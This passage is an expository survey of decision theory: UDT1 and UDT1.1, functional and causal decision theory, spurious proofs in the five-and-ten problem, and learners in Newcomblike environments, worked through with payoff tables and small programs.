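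In the blackmail problem, scoring whole strategies favours refusing, because an agent that would refuse never gets the letter. Perfect prediction equilibrium leads to the opposite recommendation, because it treats the impossibility of a letter followed by a refusal as a reason why the agent can't refuse. This removes the agent's only defence against blackmail, whereas the same reasoning in the desert problem forces the agent to do what is best for it anyway.

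Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) extends the approach to games in which players don't see every earlier move. Such an equilibrium is then no longer guaranteed to exist. For example, some games in which players choose simultaneously have none.

### Comparison of the methods

The last two columns assume a perfect driver and a perfect blackmailer. For the methods that use mistakes, these columns show the recommendation as the probability of a mistake approaches zero.

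| Method | What it needs | Cases it covers | Hitchhiker | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallible predictor | An error rate for each strategy, and an observation that stays the same as the rate changes | Problems with definite probabilities for every strategy, including chance events | Pay | Refuse |
| Selten's trembling hand | Small mistakes that don't depend on the other player's strategy | Games between players with preferences | Don't pay | Pay |
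| Nirvana trick with infinite reward | Deterministic strategies and worst-case choice | Pseudocausal problems; others need a repair such as a 0⁺ chance | Tie without a repair, pay with one | Refuse |
| Perfect prediction equilibrium | A predictor with preferences, and players who all regard their choices as predictable | Finite games without chance or ties, in the original version | Pay | Pay |

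## Is it enough to choose the best response to each observation separately?

Without a predictor, an agent can wait for an observation, choose the best response to it, and leave the rest of the table blank. This saves a lot of work and, as the separability proof showed, does no worse than filling in the whole table. Whether the same is true with a predictor depends on what the agent compares when it chooses.

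An agent that updates on its observation before choosing a response does badly. For example, a hitchhiker who has reached town treats being there as settled and keeps the $50 instead of paying the driver, so a driver who predicts this leaves the hitchhiker in the desert. UDT1, Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory, also chooses each response separately but doesn't update, which is enough to solve the hitchhiker's problem. In 2010, however, Dai found a simple problem where this isn't enough, because the responses to two different observations must be coordinated.

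### How UDT1 chooses

UDT1 uses the mathematical intuition to work out the expected utility of each possible output for the input it has received, and returns the best one. The input determines which entry of the table the algorithm fills in, but UDT1 never uses it as evidence about which history it is in.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* includes an example in which ignoring evidence does no harm. An urn contains five red and five white balls. Someone draws them one at a time without putting them back, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up.

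Suppose the first ball is red. An agent that updates would say 4/9, because four of the nine remaining balls are red. UDT1 keeps every possible order of the balls in its calculation, including those that begin with white. But in the orders that begin with white, the algorithm never receives the input "red", so its answer to that input doesn't affect their scores. The comparison therefore depends only on the orders that begin with red, and 4/9 gives the best average score across them.

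With a predictor, some histories depend on the agent's output for an input that the agent never receives in those histories. In the hitchhiker problem, the desert history depends on UDT1's response to "town" because the driver makes the prediction by calling UDT1 with that same input. If the driver predicts perfectly, UDT1 pays when it receives "town", because paying yields −50 and refusing yields −1,000,000.

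### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks the agent for its $100 if a coin lands heads, and on tails pays $10,000 to an agent that would have handed over the money. With a perfect prediction, UDT1 makes this comparison when it receives the input "heads":

| Response to "heads" | Money after heads | Money after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| hand over $100 | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
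| refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

An agent using UDT1 hands over the money because it considers both columns, whereas an agent that updates on the coin would consider only the column for heads and refuse.

Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect. Handing over the money costs $100 on half of all occasions, or $50 on average. If doing so raises the chance of Omega's payment after tails by d, it adds $5,000 × d to the average payoff. UDT1 therefore hands over the money whenever d is more than one percentage point. An Omega that is right 51% of the time, both about agents who would hand over the money and about agents who wouldn't, meets this condition.

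The hitchhiker problem differs from counterfactual mugging. If the driver predicts perfectly, only agents that would pay reach town, so an agent that pays there has already benefited from being disposed to pay. In counterfactual mugging, an agent is equally likely to be asked for money whether or not it would pay, and once asked, it knows that paying brings it nothing in this history. Many people who would happily pay the driver therefore object to paying in counterfactual mugging. A later section discusses their objections.

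In both problems, the payoff depends on the response to a single input, so UDT1 can find the best strategy just by choosing the best response to that input.

### Two copies

In Dai's counterexample, Omega copies an agent and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and chooses option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

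Let S be the algorithm that both copies run, so that S(1) is the choice of copy 1 and S(2) the choice of copy 2. Copy 1 can't put a value on A until it knows what S(1) = A implies about S(2). Dai considers both possibilities:

- Suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = B. Both options then look worthless, although the copies could easily have won.
- Suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Both options now look as if they will bring in $10, so copy 1 may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, and they get nothing.

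The second case is the more troubling one, because each copy confidently expects $10.

Dai's remedy is UDT1.1, which picks the best whole mapping before it looks up the entry for its input. Here there are four mappings:

| Mapping | S(1) | S(2) | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | A | A | $0 |
| S₂ | B | B | $0 |
| S₃ | A | B | $10 |
| S₄ | B | A | $10 |

S₃ and S₄ tie, and UDT1.1 takes whichever comes first in its list. Both copies use the same list, so both pick S₃. Copy 1 then returns A and Copy 2 returns B.

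The copies have to break the tie between S₃ and S₄ in the same way. If each tossed its own coin, they would pick different mappings half the time and then choose the same option, which would cut their average to $5. Copies with the same source code will share a tie-breaking rule. It is much less certain that two agents designed by someone else would share one, especially if Omega labels them ♠ and ♣ instead of 1 and 2, because the agents might not list those symbols in the same order.

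Some readers of Dai's post found all this unnecessary. One of them matched A with 1 and B with 2, guessed that his copy would do the same, and chose A. Dai answered that he hadn't meant the problem to be hard for a person. He wanted to know whether an algorithm could solve it by considering only what its own output implies about the other copy's output, and UDT1 apparently can't.

UDT1 has this problem even when there is no tie. If the copies got $11 each for S₃ and $10 each for S₄, UDT1.1 would have a unique best mapping and wouldn't need a tie-breaking rule. But under UDT1, copy 1 still couldn't value A without first knowing what copy 2 does.

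### Can a better mathematical intuition rescue UDT1?

One reader replied that UDT1 needn't fail, because Dai hadn't specified the mathematical intuition. Suppose copy 1's intuition assigns probability 1 to copy 2 choosing B, whatever copy 1 does. Copy 1 then expects $10 from A and nothing from B, so it chooses A. If copy 2's intuition assigns probability 1 to copy 1 choosing A, copy 2 chooses B. Both copies run UDT1, and each gets $10.

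The reader also offered conditions that pick out this sort of intuition without referring to the right answer. The intuition must leave no uncertainty about what follows from each output, the agent must get the utility it expects, and if someone tampered with the program to change one output, the result must match the intuition's prediction for that output. Only the intuition just described and its mirror image meet all three conditions, and UDT1 wins with either.

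A second reader called this cheating, because tailoring the intuition to the problem can make UDT1 do anything, including the worst thing possible. The mathematical intuition is supposed to be a general method for reasoning about programs, and nothing in the two-copies problem would make such a method certain of S₃ rather than S₄. The first reader conceded that the agent's builder would need another rule, such as alphabetical order, to choose between the two intuitions.

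That concession undermines most of the reply, since it still relies on a shared tie-breaking rule, now to choose an intuition instead of a mapping. But the reply is right that one step in Dai's argument is weak, because the numbers 1 and 2 are different inputs and an agent need not reason "by symmetry" from one to the other. Dai's example therefore shows that UDT1 succeeds only if its intuition already coordinates the responses to the two numbers, not that UDT1 must fail.

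### Reaching an equilibrium or selecting one

In a later discussion, two forum members disagreed about what UDT1.1 adds. Their disagreement is easier to follow if we treat each entry of the table as a separate player and give all the players the same payoff. A Nash equilibrium is then a strategy that no change to a single response would improve. In the two-copies problem, S₃ and S₄ are equilibria, but S₁, which UDT1 may choose, is not, because changing either entry would raise the payoff.

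One member argued that UDT1.1 makes more equilibria reachable, and gave two games to show that this differs from selecting among equilibria. In both games, Alice and Bob run the same algorithm in separate rooms, and each has two buttons.

In one game, Alice and Bob win $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Both pairs of matching buttons are equilibria. UDT1 selects the $200 equilibrium because Alice and Bob receive the same observation, so a single output determines what both of them do.

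In the other game, an experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. They win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Obeying is the only equilibrium. But UDT1 fails here if it has to prove what each output leads to. When Alice hears "press 1", she can't prove that obeying wins $500, because Bob may have heard "press 2", and her output for "press 1" doesn't determine her algorithm's output for "press 2". UDT1.1 avoids this problem because it can prove that the mapping "always obey" wins $500.

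The other member considered an agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs. If Alice believes that Bob obeys with probability p whatever she does, obeying is worth 100 + 400p and disobeying is worth 100p, so she obeys. UDT1 would go wrong only if she thought that her obeying made Bob sufficiently less likely to obey. On this view, choosing each response separately can usually lead to *some* equilibrium, but UDT1.1 is needed to make sure it is the best one.

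They agreed that the answer depends on how one formalises the mathematical intuition, which nobody had done. The two-copies problem partly supports each of their positions. If the intuition relies on proofs, UDT1 can't reach S₃ or S₄. If it uses probabilities, a copy that gives the other an even chance of choosing A is indifferent between its options, and the copies need a shared choice of mapping to resolve this.

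### The absent-minded driver

UDT1 evaluates a change to one entry of the table everywhere the world uses that entry. A causal decision theorist considers a smaller change, to one act on one occasion, and holds everything else fixed, including the agent's acts on other occasions. The absent-minded driver, a problem Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997, shows the difference with a single observation and no predictor.

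A motorist passes two exits that look the same and can't remember, on reaching one, whether it is the first or the second. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Because the observation is the same at both exits, the motorist's strategy is just a probability p of driving on. Its expected utility is

$$EU(p)=4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

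Suppose the motorist follows this strategy and arrives at an exit. They always reach the first exit and reach the second on two trips out of three, so if they count expected visits, the chance that this is the first exit is 3/5. Leaving is then worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Driving on from the first exit is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, because the motorist will leave at the second with probability 1/3 and drive on with probability 2/3. Driving on from the second exit is worth 1. The average value of driving on is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, the same as leaving, so the motorist has no reason to depart from the strategy.

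A strategy is *ratifiable* if an agent who follows it everywhere else cannot do better by departing from it at a single decision. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) credits Piccione and Rubinstein with proving that the best strategy to choose in advance is always ratifiable in problems of this kind. The result assumes that the agent weighs its possible positions by how often it expects to be in them, and that only the agent and its exact copies make decisions in the problem.

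Other strategies can be ratifiable too. If the values are instead 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both, the best strategy is always to drive on, which gets 2. But a motorist who always leaves can be sure that any exit they arrive at is the first. Leaving now gets 1, whereas driving on would take them to the second exit, where they would leave and get 0. So always leaving is ratifiable even though it gets half as much as the best strategy. UDT1 avoids this problem because changing its one entry to "drive on" changes what happens at both exits.

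### Memoryless environments

*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor, 2016) extends the result to problems with several observations. In a memoryless environment, the agent's response depends only on its current observation. The same observation can occur in different states of the world, and the expected number of steps must be finite. Predictors fit this framework if they work by running a copy of the agent.

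The "SIA" in the title is the self-indication assumption, which here amounts to the motorist's rule of counting expected visits. Taylor proves that every best strategy is ratifiable under this rule. If the agent shifts a little probability from response b to response a for one observation, expected utility changes in proportion to how much better a is than b, averaged over the states where the agent might be and weighted by expected visits. If a were better by that measure, a small shift would improve the strategy, so the strategy couldn't have been the best.

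Counterfactual mugging shows how the weights work. If Omega predicts by running a copy, the agent that hears "heads" is equally often the real agent after heads and the copy after tails. Handing over the money loses $100 in the first position and gains $10,000 in the second. The average gain is $4,950, which is exactly the difference between 5,050 and 100 in the earlier table. An agent that follows causal decision theory and thinks it may be the copy therefore does what UDT1 does. (As an earlier section described, people dispute whether it should think so.)

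Taylor points out that the converse fails, for the same reason that players with identical goals can settle on an inferior equilibrium. In the two-copies problem, tossing a fair coin for both inputs is ratifiable. If the other copy tosses a coin, A and B each win half the time, so neither copy can do better by changing its choice. The coin-tossers average $5, while UDT1.1 gets $10.

### Predictors that don't run a copy

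Cooper and colleagues ask whether the same approach works when the environment depends on the agent in some other way. They start with the ordinary Newcomb problem. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or the predictor's simulation, causal decision theory favours taking one box by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

A predictor could be right 75% of the time by tossing a coin, simulating the agent on tails, and filling the box at random on heads. The agent then appears once after heads and twice after tails. If the agent counts expected appearances, it has a 1/3 chance of being the simulation, and taking one box still has the higher expected payoff, by about $332,667.

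Their main example is harder to turn into simulations. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each can stay silent or testify against the other. Theodora faces the decision twice, with a drug wiping her memory in between, and she counts as silent only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets these utilities:

| | Theodora silent both times | Theodora testifies at least once |
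|---|---|---|
| Dorothea stays silent | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea testifies | 5 | 2 |

Theodora thinks much as Dorothea does, but is less decisive. If Dorothea stays silent with probability p, Theodora does so each time with probability

$$F(p)=\tfrac16+2p^2-\tfrac43p^3$$

This formula happens to be what one would get if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. Theodora decides twice, so there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, and Dorothea gives herself a 6/7 chance of being simulated. With these beliefs, three of her strategies are ratifiable:

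| Probability of silence | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | about 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | about 2.19 |

The last of these is her best strategy. The middle one also passes the test, even though it is the worst of all her possible strategies. It passes because the test covers only small changes, and at a minimum point these make no difference to first order.

Cooper and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs exist whenever the dependence is differentiable, meaning roughly that it has no jumps or sharp corners. They replace the number of copies with weights that measure how strongly each part of the environment responds to a small change in the agent's strategy, so they don't need literal simulations. Every best strategy is then compatible with causal decision theory.

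The approach has limits. In the main setting the agent has only one observation, and no reasonable theory of where the agent is works for some problems with jumps. A jump occurs, for example, if a driver stops only for passengers who are certain to pay and leaves behind someone who would pay with probability 0.999. Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that an agent that already has the best strategy can keep it, and an agent that starts with a different ratifiable strategy has no reason to switch.

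### Learning the value of each response

A learning program can get into this position without anyone planning it. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study programs that keep a running estimate of each action's reward. Such a program mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries the others. In the environments they study, the reward depends on the action and also directly on the program's strategy, meaning the probability with which it takes each action.

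One of these environments is a small Newcomb problem. If the program takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the large box with probability p. The large box is worth 10 when full, and the other box is always worth 5. Taking one box therefore yields 10p on average, and taking both yields 10p + 5. Since taking both yields 5 more for every p, the program shifts towards it. But the strategy's average reward is 5 + 5p, which falls from 10 to 5 as p goes from 1 to 0. The program correctly learns which action is better under its current strategy, but ends up with half the reward it could have had.

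Bell and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for a broad class of learners. Suppose a program's probability of choosing the highest-valued action approaches 1, and its estimates become accurate if its strategy settles down. Then it can settle only on a ratifiable strategy. If the program stops exploring early, it has to meet only a weaker condition, that the actions it takes are equally good. Always taking one box meets this condition, because the program no longer finds out what taking both would bring.

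In a problem called Death in Damascus, the program can't converge to any strategy. A person chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the person will be. Choosing each city with probability 1/2 is both the best strategy and the only ratifiable one, but a program that nearly always takes the option it currently rates highest never chooses evenly.

These environments can arise without a mind reader. Bell and colleagues describe self-driving cars that try out careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days. Other motorists don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the cars the same on both, and careful driving looks good. Once people know that the cars are always careful, they cut in front of them more often, and some of the benefit disappears. The experiment overstated the value of careful driving as a strategy because it measured only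 the value of individual careful acts.

Some learners do find the best strategy in certain problems, such as rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the program's strategy, where it is best to choose each of the three moves with equal probability. Bell and colleagues also mention programs that learn to predict the value of whole strategies. In principle this avoids the problem, but it isn't yet clear how practical it is.

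### The cost of searching every strategy

UDT1.1 avoids all the inferior equilibria by computing the expected utility of every mapping, but there can be very many mappings. Suppose an agent has two possible actions in every round and receives a yes-or-no observation after each round. Over six rounds, it may have to act after any of 63 sequences of observations (counting the empty sequence at the start), so there are 2⁶³ possible mappings, or about nine quintillion. Each extra round roughly squares the number.

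No shortcut for finding the best strategy works in every environment. For any strategy, there is an environment that rewards an agent for having exactly that strategy and punishes it if even one entry differs. Until the agent tries the right strategy, its failures don't help it choose which one to try next. The agent also needs to know the environment, and if the environment can respond in any way to the whole strategy, describing that environment takes an enormous list of numbers. UDT1.1 assumes the problem description includes this information.

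Diffractor made these points in 2024 at the start of a series on an intermediate version, UDT1.01. Diffractor argues that progress had stalled because people wanted good behaviour in every possible environment, which no algorithm can deliver, and proposes simplifying assumptions that rule out most environments. The algorithm would then choose much as UDT1 does, improving its strategy until no small change helps. It would give up the coordination between different observations that Dai had introduced UDT1.1 to achieve.

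Changing one response at a time and keeping each improvement could take far less computation, since there are only 63 changes to test at each step of the six-round problem. If both copies in Dai's problem simulated the same search from S₁, a single change would take them to S₃ or S₄, and both would get $10.

But improving a strategy one entry at a time can also stop before reaching the best strategy. Take the game with prizes of $100 and $200 for matching buttons, and suppose that Alice and Bob have different numbers on their doors, so that the strategy has a separate entry for each of them. If the starting strategy has both press button 1, changing either entry alone lowers the payoff from $100 to nothing. The process stops there, although changing both entries together would win $200.

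## How can an agent that has only one strategy evaluate the others?

To search for a good strategy, an agent must score strategies other than its own. Someone outside the problem can do this by running the world program on each strategy in turn. This is harder for the agent, because a deterministic program computes exactly one function. If the hitchhiker's program returns "pay" for the input "town", then "this program returns 'don't pay' for 'town'" is mathematically false, like "7 × 8 = 54", and the agent may be able to prove that it is false. Yet the agent pays because it would get −1,000,000 if that sentence were true. In McAllister's version of UDT, the mathematical intuition M has to supply this figure.

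An agent that has only one strategy can't use ordinary conditional probability to evaluate the others. The probability of B given A is P(A and B) divided by P(A). As Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019), this is 0/0 if the agent is certain it won't do A.

People seem able to reason about some mathematical falsehoods. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. P = NP says roughly that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. We can imagine how encryption on the internet would fail if this were true, and our reasoning would still look sensible after someone proved that P ≠ NP. But by the principle of explosion, a contradiction implies every statement, so logic alone can't favour this conclusion over any other.

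### A prize that depends on a digit of pi

In 2010, Gary Drescher posed a version of the transparent Newcomb problem in which an agent can end up acting as if it could change a digit of pi. Let E be the statement that a certain digit of pi is 0, and D the statement that the agent would take only the large box on seeing it full. The predictor fills the large box if exactly one of these statements is true. The agent hasn't calculated the digit, so it gives E a probability of 10%. It values the digit being 0 as much as a billion dollars.

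Suppose the agent sees a full box and treats this as settled, so that exactly one of D and E is true. If it takes only the large box, D is true, so the digit isn't 0 and the total is 1,000,000. If it takes both, D is false, so the digit is 0 and the total is 1,001,001,000. The agent takes both boxes because this implies that the digit is 0, although nothing it does can affect pi.

Wei Dai replied with a world program that avoids this mistake. Slightly rewritten, it is:

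```python
def world(strategy, i):
    E = (pi_digit(i) == 0)
    D = (strategy("full") == "one")      # the prediction
    bonus = 1_000_000_000 if E else 0
    if D != E:
        seen, prize = "full", 1_000_000
    else:
        seen, prize = "empty", 0
    if strategy(seen) == "one":          # what the agent does
        return prize + bonus
    else:
        return prize + 1_000 + bonus
```

The predictor ignores the response to an empty box, so the agent should take both boxes if it sees one. That leaves the response to a full box:

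| Response to a full box | Digit is 0 (10%) | Digit isn't 0 (90%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| take only the large box | empty: 1,000,001,000 | full: 1,000,000 | 100,900,100 |
| take both | full: 1,001,001,000 | empty: 1,000 | 100,101,000 |

Taking only the large box is better by 799,100. The billion adds 100,000,000 to both rows, so it doesn't affect the choice. UDT1 gets this right because it doesn't use the full box as evidence, so it never infers the digit from its own response.

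### A second program for the same events

One reader of the thread found this elegant but thought that the important step came before the calculation, when Dai decided to use the same strategy for the prediction and the act. The reader offered another program, in which the predictor examines a fixed copy of the agent's code and only the act varies. Leaving out the billion, its expected payoffs are:

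| Response to a full box | The copy would take one | The copy would take both |
|---|---|---|
| take only the large box | 900,100 | 100,900 |
| take both | 901,000 | 101,000 |

Taking both boxes is now better by $900 or $100, depending on the copy. Both programs describe the same physical events and differ only in the payoffs they assign to responses that the agent doesn't give. A decision theory's main job is to work out what would follow from those responses, so the reader suspected that choosing a convenient program amounted to assuming UDT1's answer. The hitchhiker's program raised the same worry when we replaced the driver's prediction with a fixed variable.

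A defender of Dai's program answered that the world program is part of the problem, and that a problem with two non-equivalent translations is underspecified. This doesn't help much, because someone who takes both boxes and someone who takes one can agree on every physical detail of the story and still disagree about which program to use.

Dai replied that an agent would consider all possible world programs and look for those that call it with its actual inputs, including its memories and any evidence about the set-up. That explains how an agent could learn that it faces transparent boxes. The agent still has to decide whether the predictor's copy of it should change when it considers a different response.

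The most effective reply was that, if the agent's strategy can differ from the copy's, the predictor is simulating someone else. In the table, the agent and the copy agree only in the top left and bottom right cells. These contain 900,100 and 101,000, the same values Dai's program gives without the billion. In the other two cells, the predictor is wrong about this agent. But the reply still needs a rule for what else in the world must change when the agent's response changes.

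### Cutting the agent out of the world

The reader who objected to Leong's use of "meaningless" proposed a two-stage procedure. The agent first removes every instance of itself from its model of the world, including any copy inside a predictor. It then inserts the same candidate strategy into every gap this leaves and works out what happens.

In the hitchhiker problem, the agent removes its own program from its model of the town and of the driver's calculation. If it inserts "don't pay" in both places, the driver in the model leaves it in the desert. This does not contradict the agent's real program, which pays, because that program is no longer in the model. A perfect predictor causes no special difficulty, since her calculation is another place where the agent's program appears.

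Leong agreed that this gives the right answer but asked what kind of real hitchhiker the inserted strategy describes. His own answer uses responses to inputs that represent impossible situations, and it fits easily into this procedure because the agent inserts a function from inputs to responses.

The difficult part for the agent is finding the instances of its program. If the program always returns "yes" and the agent looks for everything in the world equivalent to it, a stranger's "yes" to an offer of coffee also matches. When the agent considers answering "no", it would then have to imagine the stranger going without coffee. Comparing whole strategies makes such coincidences rarer, but a sheet of paper that happens to list the same responses would still count as an instance of the agent.

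The test can also be too strict. A driver who is right 99% of the time isn't equivalent to the agent, so the agent wouldn't remove her prediction, even though it depends on what the agent would do. The proposer concluded that how one proves two things equivalent may matter. We can show that the perfect driver's calculation matches the agent's without knowing the answer, but we can show that the stranger's answer matches only because we already know that the agent says "yes".

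### The five-and-ten problem

An agent could instead leave itself in the model and try to prove what each action leads to. Demski and Garrabrant use a very simple choice to show how this can go wrong. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it gets, so U always equals A. The agent knows its own source code and works as follows:

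```text
Search for a proof of a sentence of the form
    "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y"
where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10, and x is greater than y.
If the search finds one, take $5. Otherwise take $10.
```

If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. This happens even though taking the $10 yields more, which seems to rule out a proof that taking the $5 is better.

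The reason is a result in logic called *Löb's theorem*. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", the theorem says that it can prove P. Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds a proof, and takes $5 because 5 is greater than 0.
2. It therefore gets $5, which makes the first half of P true. "A = 10" is false, and a falsehood implies anything, so the second half is true as well.
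3. This reasoning is simple enough for the formal system to carry out, so the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Every step is valid, but P is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Further thought won't correct the mistake, since the agent never finds out what it would have gotten by taking the $10.

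The agent's code seems rigged, because it looks only for proofs that favour the $5. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes how a less rigged design could also fail. Suppose the universe performs a long calculation before handing over the $10. A natural proof that the $10 is better has to include this calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it, because it only needs to show that the agent doesn't take the $10. An agent that looks at short proofs first may therefore find the spurious one first. If the long calculation ended in a payment of $0 instead of $10, the agent would be right to take the $5, but perhaps still for a spurious reason.

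### How to avoid spurious proofs

One solution is to search in a different order. The algorithm in Soares and Fallenstein's paper goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for an action that provably leads to each, and takes the first such action it finds. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with the $10 outcome and proves that taking the $10 leads to it, so it never considers the sentence that misled the other agent.

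The main example is a *prisoner's dilemma* against an identical program. Each program cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The algorithm first looks for a way to get 3 and finds none, because the programs always act alike. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates.

This doesn't depend on choosing convenient examples. Suppose the system could prove that the agent won't take some action a. It could then also prove that a leads to the best outcome on the list, since a falsehood implies anything, so the algorithm would stop while still looking for the best outcome. It couldn't return a without contradicting the proof, so it would return some other action that provably leads to the best outcome. Because the agent actually takes that action, it gets that outcome. In every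 other case, no action is provably ruled out, so spurious proofs of this kind can't arise.

The algorithm needs an oracle that determines whether a proof exists, however long. It also works only if the consequences of a good action are provable, which is a problem when outcomes depend on chance. The guarantee applies only when the algorithm analyzes itself. Suppose it instead analyzes a program that always chooses Low, where High, Med and Low lead to 3, 2 and 1. That program provably doesn't choose Med, so the algorithm can prove that if the program chooses Med, the result is 3. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it recommends Med.

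Another method is a form of the "chicken rule" mentioned earlier, in which the agent takes any action that it proves it won't take, so no action is ever provably ruled out. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar fix for agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. The agent takes every action with some small probability, so it never has to divide by zero, and it can learn from occasions when simpler versions of itself tried unusual actions.

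Such accidents can also mislead an agent. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent choosing between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would have done, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. If the agent almost always takes the $1, it takes the $100 only when a ray has struck, and loses $900 overall. An evidential decision theorist who knows this keeps taking the $1. She has a probability for every action, but she judges taking the $100 only by cases in which a ray has struck.

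The agent can instead ignore some of what it knows about itself. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* suggests that an agent facing the two bills should forget that it maximises money, and remember only that it takes the $5 with some probability p. Every p then describes a possible agent, and p = 0 is clearly best. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent also has to forget that it has seen a full box, because if the predictor is perfect, the full box reveals the agent's response.

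An agent can also forget too much to evaluate its options. Suppose that people who take only the large box are then offered a choice between $1,000 and $2,000, while those who take both are offered a choice between nothing and $10 million. If the agent forgets that it prefers more money to less, it can't tell which amount it would choose, so "take both boxes" has no definite value. The post's remedy is to evaluate all the decisions together as one strategy. The best strategy is then to take both boxes and accept the $10 million.

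A fix discussed under *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* likewise stops the proof system from using the agent's source code as an axiom. One commenter observed that this solves the problem by restoring a clean barrier between the decision process and everything else. Most of these methods fit that description, since the agent can consider another response only if it keeps some fact about itself out of the calculation.

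### Changing the decision function

Functional decision theory models the world as a graph whose arrows show which variables depend on which. To evaluate an action, a causal decision theorist sets the variable for her physical act and recalculates only what the act affects, which leaves the predictor's forecast unchanged. A functional decision theorist instead sets a variable for the output of her decision function on a given input. The forecast and the act both depend on this variable, so both change.

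Take the transparent problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Fiona, who follows the theory, sees a full box. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if the large one were empty. The two interventions give

$$EU(\text{one box if full})=0.99\times 1{,}000{,}000+0.01\times 1{,}000q=990{,}000+10q$$

$$EU(\text{both if full})=0.01\times 1{,}001{,}000+0.99\times 1{,}000q=10{,}010+990q$$

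Taking one box is better whatever q is. When Fiona considers taking both, she imagines that the large box would probably have been empty, even though she can see that it is full. She can consider this option even though she may be almost certain that her function returns "one box", because she sets the variable by hand instead of working out what her source code implies. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these imagined scenarios to notes on scratch paper that the agent uses to choose but doesn't have to believe.

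Yudkowsky and Soares also defend their choice of what to change when imagining alternatives. A working calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048. They argue that changing the agent's act while holding her decision function fixed is like imagining that the calculator shows 3159 while the sum is still 7336. The comparison explains their view well but probably won't persuade a causal decision theorist, who is willing to imagine a malfunctioning calculator. They acknowledge that each theory has its own way of imagining alternatives, and they prefer to judge theories by how much utility each achieves.

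The calculation works only if someone supplies the right graph. Yudkowsky and Soares say that constructing one from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Soares and Fallenstein describe some of the obstacles. An agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in another programming language or in disguise. It would also need a rule for an opponent that copies it 80% of the time, and for programs that act on a rough model of it without containing its code.

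MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate two ideas that functional decision theory combines. Their graphs have one node for the agent's decision and another for its *decision rule*, which determines how the decision depends on the observation. In problems with a single decision, the rule is what we have been calling a strategy. Writing R for this node, the expected utility of a strategy is

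$$EU(\pi)=E[U\mid do(R=\pi)]$$

where "do" means setting R to π and recalculating everything that depends on it. The calculation doesn't condition on what the agent has observed.

What depends on R is still open to interpretation. Suppose two robots in a prisoner's dilemma have identical source code, which a separate process turns into a working strategy for each. We could change the result of this process for one robot only, in which case the other stays as it was. Or we could imagine the code itself producing a different strategy wherever it runs, in which case both robots change. MacDermott and colleagues call these *physical* and *logical* causality, and show that the difference affects some problems and not others:

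| Theory | What the agent varies | Transparent Newcomb | Identical robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | its act, given what it observes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateless causal | its rule, with physical causality | one box | defect |
| Functional | its rule, with logical causality | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | its beliefs, by conditioning on its rule | one box | cooperate |

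So an agent doesn't need logical causality to take one box in the transparent problem. Varying the rule and ignoring the observation is enough, as long as the prediction depends on the rule.

The difference also affects how an agent could learn the value of other strategies. With physical causality, a researcher could in principle assign rules to similar agents at random and record how well each rule does. In the hitchhiker's case, the researcher would send payers and non-payers into the desert and count how many of each come back. An updateless evidential theorist could learn the same thing from existing records of payers and non-payers. MacDermott and colleagues think this theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, which has no comparable experiment. But updateless evidential theory conditions on the agent's rule, so an agent certain of its own rule will again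 divide by zero when it evaluates the others.

### Changing the source code

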